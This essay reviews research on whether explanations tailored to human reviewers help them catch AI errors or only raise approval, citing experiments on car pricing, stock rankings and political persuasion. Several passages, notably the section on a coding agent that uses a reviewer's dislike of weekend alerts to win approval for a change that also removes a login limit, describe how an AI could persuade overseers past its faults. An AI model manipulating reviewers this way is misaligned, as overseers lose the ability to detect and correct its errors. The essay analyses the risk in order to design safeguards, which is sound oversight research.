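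The experiments can't show how much the trait contributed, because nobody received the policy the system learned for the other trait group. Nor did anyone receive a policy that responded to the AI's errors and the person's knowledge but ignored need for cognition. If people had done as well with either policy, the personality questions would have been unnecessary. Groups that received these policies would be easy to add, but they would need to be large. On 15 questions, chance makes a person's score vary by about 11 percentage points. If real differences between people bring that to 15 points, detecting a three-point benefit from the right policy would take about 390 people with each policy. The second experiment had about 160, with only about half in each trait group.

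In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more when they always saw an explanation alone than when they always saw it with a recommendation, but they also gave more wrong answers when the AI was wrong. People high in the trait didn't show this pattern. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that some people rely too much on AI because they think about a misleading explanation and find it plausible. If so, getting people to engage more with explanations, as much of the tailoring in the tutoring research aims to do, won't always help them catch errors.

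An earlier experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, on choosing healthier food, suggested the opposite. According to Cau and Spano, explanations without recommendations improved learning more for people high in need for cognition than for people low in it. A company that wanted to train its reviewers would have given the explanation-only version to those high in need for cognition based on the food study, but to those low in it based on the exercise study.

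## Do tailored explanations expose errors or win agreement?

Overseers can decide correctly most of the time without catching any errors, so we have to judge tailoring by how it affects how often they accept wrong output. Recent experiments with untailored explanations show how an explanation can improve people's decisions without helping them find more errors.

### Accepting more of everything

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications, an asking price and an AI's verdict, which was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw a written explanation. Some saw two further AI verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the specifications.

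Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points among people who saw only the overall verdict, and by 3.8 points among people who also saw the separate verdicts. The gain came from people accepting more of the AI's right verdicts, 74.6% with an explanation and 69.9% without. They rejected 37.7% of its wrong verdicts with an explanation and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the false-trust experiment, people who saw only an argument for the AI's answer likewise accepted more right answers and no fewer wrong ones.

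The separate verdicts raised acceptance of right verdicts from 69.8% to 74.7%, but they did harm by cutting rejection of wrong ones from 41.9% to 35.8%. The harm occurred when the photographs and the specifications pointed to the same answer. People took this as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was no more reliable when the two agreed. In these cases, people who could see the agreement rejected 25.0% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 37.5% for people who couldn't. Seeing the two disagree made no difference.

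With the plainest display, people accepted right verdicts 11.6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With both explanations and separate verdicts, the gap was 12.8 points. People were barely better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, but they accepted both kinds eight to ten points more often. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every verdict.

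The value of that trade depends on how harmful a missed error is. For every 100 listings, the separate verdicts led people to accept about 3.7 more right verdicts and 1.5 more wrong ones. The display therefore did harm on balance if accepting a wrong verdict is more than 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one. If an AI were right 95% of the time and people reacted the same way, the threshold would be about 15 times, which the harm from a missed tumor could easily exceed.

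A similar pattern appeared with harder questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people the questions that a small OpenAI model was least sure about. Showing them the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. The smaller gain was not statistically significant, though with fewer than 200 questions the study could have missed a real gain. People also tended to focus on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

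Xu and colleagues also tried having the model split each question into parts and having people answer the parts it was unsure about. This help didn't favor the questions the model had got right. Xu and colleagues suggest that people avoided overreliance because they didn't see the model's answers, but their description of the procedure says the answers were shown, so the reason is unclear. The method failed at spotting deceptive behavior by an AI. The model had split each conversation by subject matter, such as gardening advice, so people were never asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

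### An AI that argued for an assigned ranking

None of these explanations changed from person to person. The most informative experiment on personalized arguments is in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026). In it, 240 Americans who had invested in stocks ranked three real but unnamed pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI and then ranked them again. Before and during the conversation, they could look up each company's price history, basic figures, a case for investing and a case against.

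The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in rotation, regardless of what the participant thought. The AI argued for that ranking and presented it as its own judgment. It followed the same six steps with everyone: it stated its ranking, defended its first choice, compared first with second, compared second with third, restated its criteria and summed up. It could use only the facts on display.

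Rahman and colleagues switched two kinds of tailoring on or off independently, which gave four groups of 60. One kind matched the AI's manner to the participant's Big Five personality traits, so that a very extraverted person got exclamation marks and emojis. Without this matching, the AI wrote in a flat tone. The other fitted the AI's arguments to the participant's circumstances. For this, the AI received the person's age group, occupation, income, household, location and values, among other details, and had to tie every reply to at least one fact about their life. In all four groups, the AI received the participant's first ranking and their reasons for it.

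Tailoring the arguments to people's circumstances made them much more likely to change their ranking. With tailoring, 59.2% changed it (71 of 120), compared with 35.0% without (42 of 120). The odds of changing it were 2.76 times as high with tailoring (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 4.68).

The researchers measured how far each person's ranking was from the AI's by adding up how many places each company was from its place in the AI's ranking. The total is 0 for identical rankings, 2 if two neighbors are swapped, and 4 at most. On average, people moved 1.48 places closer to the AI's ranking with tailoring and 0.98 places closer without it. The odds of a larger move toward the AI were about twice as high with tailoring (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38).

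Rahman and colleagues tested eight outcomes for each kind of tailoring, so they used the Holm correction, which raises p-values to allow for the number of tests. The move toward the AI remained significant (p = 0.028). Matching the AI's manner raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 40.8% to 53.3%, but this difference was no longer significant after correction (p rose from 0.044 to 0.351). Matching the manner also didn't bring people closer to the AI's ranking. However, participants noticed it much less than the references to their own lives, so the experiment doesn't show that style can never matter.

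Tailoring the arguments had no detectable effect on any measure of people's opinion of the AI. The researchers asked about the quality and correctness of its advice, its intelligence and likeability, two kinds of trust, and whether people would use it again. Correctness, for example, scored 5.42 out of 7 with tailored arguments and 5.38 without. Participants did feel more influenced (5.20 compared with 4.46), so they had noticed what the AI was doing, but they still changed their rankings. An employer who relied on a survey of trust would have concluded that the tailoring had no effect.

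### What a changed ranking means

The researchers picked three companies that were about equally good investments, so no ranking was right or wrong. The experiment therefore can't show that tailored arguments led anyone to accept an error or make a worse choice. Someone close to retirement has good reason to care about risk, and she may learn something useful from an argument that connects a company's risks to her age.

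However, the AI would have used her age to support whichever ranking it was assigned. If that ranking put the riskiest company first, the AI had to make that company sound right for a woman of 62. So an argument that fit her life was no evidence that the ranking suited her. People may have moved toward the AI's ranking mainly when it did suit them, but nobody measured that.

Tailoring affected the rankings but had no detectable effect on participants' ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely they were to invest in each company. The conversation shifted these ratings in favor of the AI's first choice over its last by 27.6 points with tailoring and 27.4 without, though the data are compatible with a difference of nearly ten points in either direction. Tailoring may have changed people's preferences slightly, enough to swap two companies they had rated almost equally but too little to show up in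 the ratings. If so, it could still matter to an overseer, who has to approve or reject and can't record that a decision was close.

Less experienced investors changed their rankings more often than experienced ones (52.0% compared with 38.6%), though this difference was not significant after correction either. There was no reliable evidence that tailoring affected less experienced investors more. This is worth testing again with people who review work outside their own field, since they have less knowledge to test a persuasive argument against.

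### How much personalization adds to persuasion

Other researchers have studied persuasion by AI directly, mostly on politics and consumer choices, and their results conflict. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 participants and found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones.

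The best-known result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person without it.

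That figure combines the effect of debating an AI with the effect of personalization. To isolate personalization, we have to compare GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues first reported that this difference was significant, but withdrew the claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. They now estimate that personalization raised the odds by 48.7%, but the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07), so it may have helped a lot or not at all.

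*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a far larger project, found that personalization made language models slightly more persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations were personalized in three ways, ranging from telling the model the person's opinion and reasons to training it on personal data. On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. The typical conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over telling it only to be as persuasive as possible.

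For an overseer, the finding about facts may be more worrying than the one about personalization, because the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. People don't seem to have been persuaded by the false claims in particular, since telling a model to make up information did not make it more convincing. The number of claims mattered more. A reviewer with 15 seconds per decision can't check 25 claims, whether or not they are tailored.

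These results conflict less with the stock-ranking experiment than they seem to. Rahman and colleagues' untailored AI already had each person's first choice and reasons, which is roughly what the simplest personalization in the political study added. The two projects also used different measures, and the investment ratings had a margin of error of nearly ten points, too large to detect a half-point shift on a 100-point scale. And people come to a political discussion with opinions they have held for years, whereas these investors had only just learned about three unnamed companies. A reviewer looking at unfamiliar code is probably more like the investors.

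Personalization can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), AI-written charity appeals fitted to the reader raised more money than generic appeals in one of two studies. Appeals fitted to the wrong kind of reader did worse than generic ones in both. But an explanation that persuades the reviewer less is a failure only when the AI is right, and it may do more good than a well-fitted one when the AI is wrong.

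### An AI that shares the reviewer's opinions or values

Tailoring can also mean agreeing with people. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in Britain discuss a topic such as space exploration with an AI that was either for or against it, and either extraverted or introverted. People found the AI more competent, trustworthy and persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their opinions more when it disagreed with them. Some of that change would probably have happened anyway, because people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Every participant talked to an AI, so we can't tell how much. Even so, the ratings were a poor guide to which AI changed people's minds.

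Matching the AI's personality to the person's did little. Introverts trusted the introverted AI less than extraverts did, the opposite of what a matching theory predicts, and personality had no detectable effect on how far opinions moved. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports a similar result from experiments on charitable giving, where an AI's personality and emotional language changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they gave.

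If a company chose an AI's style of explanation based on reviewers' ratings, it would probably end up with one that confirms their first impressions. But a reviewer who wrongly thinks a change is safe needs to be told that it isn't.

Shared values complicate this, because they can make disagreement more welcome. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisors discussing everyday dilemmas. In one, a parent must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. For someone who puts family first, one advisor recommended the family time because being present is how you care for children. Another recommended the same choice because it leaves you free for a bigger job later. The third recommended the promotion because the money would help you look after the children.

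People most often chose to consult the third kind of advisor, which appealed to their values while recommending the opposite of what those values favored. It received 40% of the choices, about eight percentage points more than the advisor that matched both their values and the decision. But choosing whom to ask is different from following the advice, and some people may have just wanted another point of view. The preference also weakened when they imagined giving the advisors new tasks. Still, a reason fitted to someone's values may lead them to consider a conclusion they would otherwise dismiss. This would help an overseer who is wrong, but it would equally help a mistaken AI get its conclusion considered.

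### When the system under review does the tailoring

Suppose a coding agent knows that its reviewer is on call at weekends and hates being woken by alerts. It tells her, truthfully, that its latest change will cut the number of weekend alerts. But an agent aiming only for her approval would have the same reason to say this if the change had also removed the limit on failed logins. The explanation would be equally clear and relevant to her, so she can't tell the two cases apart by reading it.

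Her employer can't tell from the approval rate either. In the invented figures below, 95% of an agent's changes are sound and 5% are faulty.

| Explanation | Sound changes approved | Faulty changes approved | All changes approved | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same for everyone | 80% | 40% | 78% | 79% |
| Tailored, and informative | 90% | 30% | 87% | 89% |
| Tailored, and merely persuasive | 87% | 87% | 87% | 83% |

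Both tailored explanations lead reviewers to approve 87% of changes. The persuasive one raises the share of correct decisions from 79% to 83%, but the share of faulty changes that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 13%. An employer could distinguish the two explanations only by the approval rate for faulty changes, which it can't calculate without knowing which changes are faulty. For the same reason, we learn little from the fact that players in the navigation game followed more of the AI's advice when the explanation suited their personality.

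Training on approvals would be enough to favor explanations that persuade a particular reviewer, even if the agent doesn't intend this. Those explanations could consist entirely of true statements. Skepticism may not protect her much. Rahman and colleagues cite research on deceptive AI arguments in which people doubted parts of an argument but were still influenced by the whole, especially when they knew little about the topic.

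The problem is also harder for anyone else to notice. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* argues that a chatbot that adapts its explanations to the user creates a private setting, whose omissions and goals are harder to inspect than the order of search results. A colleague who reads the explanation of the login change written for the reviewer may not realize that it mentions the weekend alerts because of who the reviewer is.

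Other parties have an interest in approval too. The company that sells the agent looks better when customers accept its work, and an employer trying to double its output may prefer a reviewer who approves quickly. Letting either of them tailor the explanations instead of the agent doesn't guarantee that the tailoring will be designed to help reviewers find errors.

### Could safeguards keep the benefit?

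Supporters of tailoring could reasonably reply that the objection is to an AI that tailors its own defense. They could propose having a separate system write the explanations, fixing the facts that every version must contain, and measuring whether overseers catch more errors. None of the research above tested this combination, but the results give some idea of how well each part would work.

A separate explainer has no work of its own to defend. It loses that advantage if its developers train it on approvals. The advantage is also smaller if the explainer uses the same underlying model as the agent, because it may overlook the same faults. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, participants took it as confirmation when two assessments by the same model agreed, and caught fewer errors as a result. Reviewers may likewise take a separate explainer's endorsement of the agent's work for a second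 opinion. A safer explainer would describe what the change does and leave the verdict to the reviewer.

Limiting an AI to a fixed set of facts protects people less than it seems to. In the stock-ranking experiment, the AI could use only the facts on display, and a check of the transcripts found that it used about as much of the evidence with tailoring as without. Participants could also read the case against every company at any time. Tailored and untailored conversations contained much the same facts, but the tailored arguments moved more rankings. When tailoring, the AI changed the emphasis and connected the facts to the person's life.

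A stricter rule would fix the order and emphasis as well, and allow tailoring only of the background a reader needs to understand the facts. A reviewer new to Go could get a note explaining that Go functions return errors as ordinary values, which a program can silently ignore, but not a reason why the change is good for her. A physician could read what switching off part of the pneumonia model means, but not that the model will shorten her waiting list. This rule would keep most of the benefit of tailoring to knowledge while excluding the kind of tailoring that moved the rankings.

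Measuring error detection is the most valuable safeguard because it could reveal that the others have failed. It is harder to do when the AI under review writes the explanations. If testers plant a fault in the agent's work and ask it to explain the result, it may point out that fault but still defend the ones it introduced itself. A fairer test would use the agent's own past mistakes and the explanations it gave at the time.

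The test would also need many wrong outputs. Mishra and colleagues recorded 960 decisions about wrong verdicts and still couldn't tell whether explanations had lowered the rejection rate by two points or not at all. An organization would need about 1,000 wrong outputs with each version of an explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 42% to 36%, like the one the separate verdicts caused. Few teams have that many, so a tailored explanation could lower the rejection rate this much for a long time before anyone noticed.

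To give users more control, Rahman and colleagues suggest measures such as showing them what outcome an AI is arguing for, whose goals that outcome serves and which personal details shaped the argument, and letting them remove those details or see an untailored version. Disclosure alone looks weak, since participants in their study noticed the tailoring and felt its influence but didn't resist it. An untailored version is more useful because a reviewer can compare it with the tailored one and see exactly what changed. Reading both every time would take too long, but a system could store both. If a faulty change got through, investigators could then check whether the tailored version had made the fault harder for the reviewer to see.
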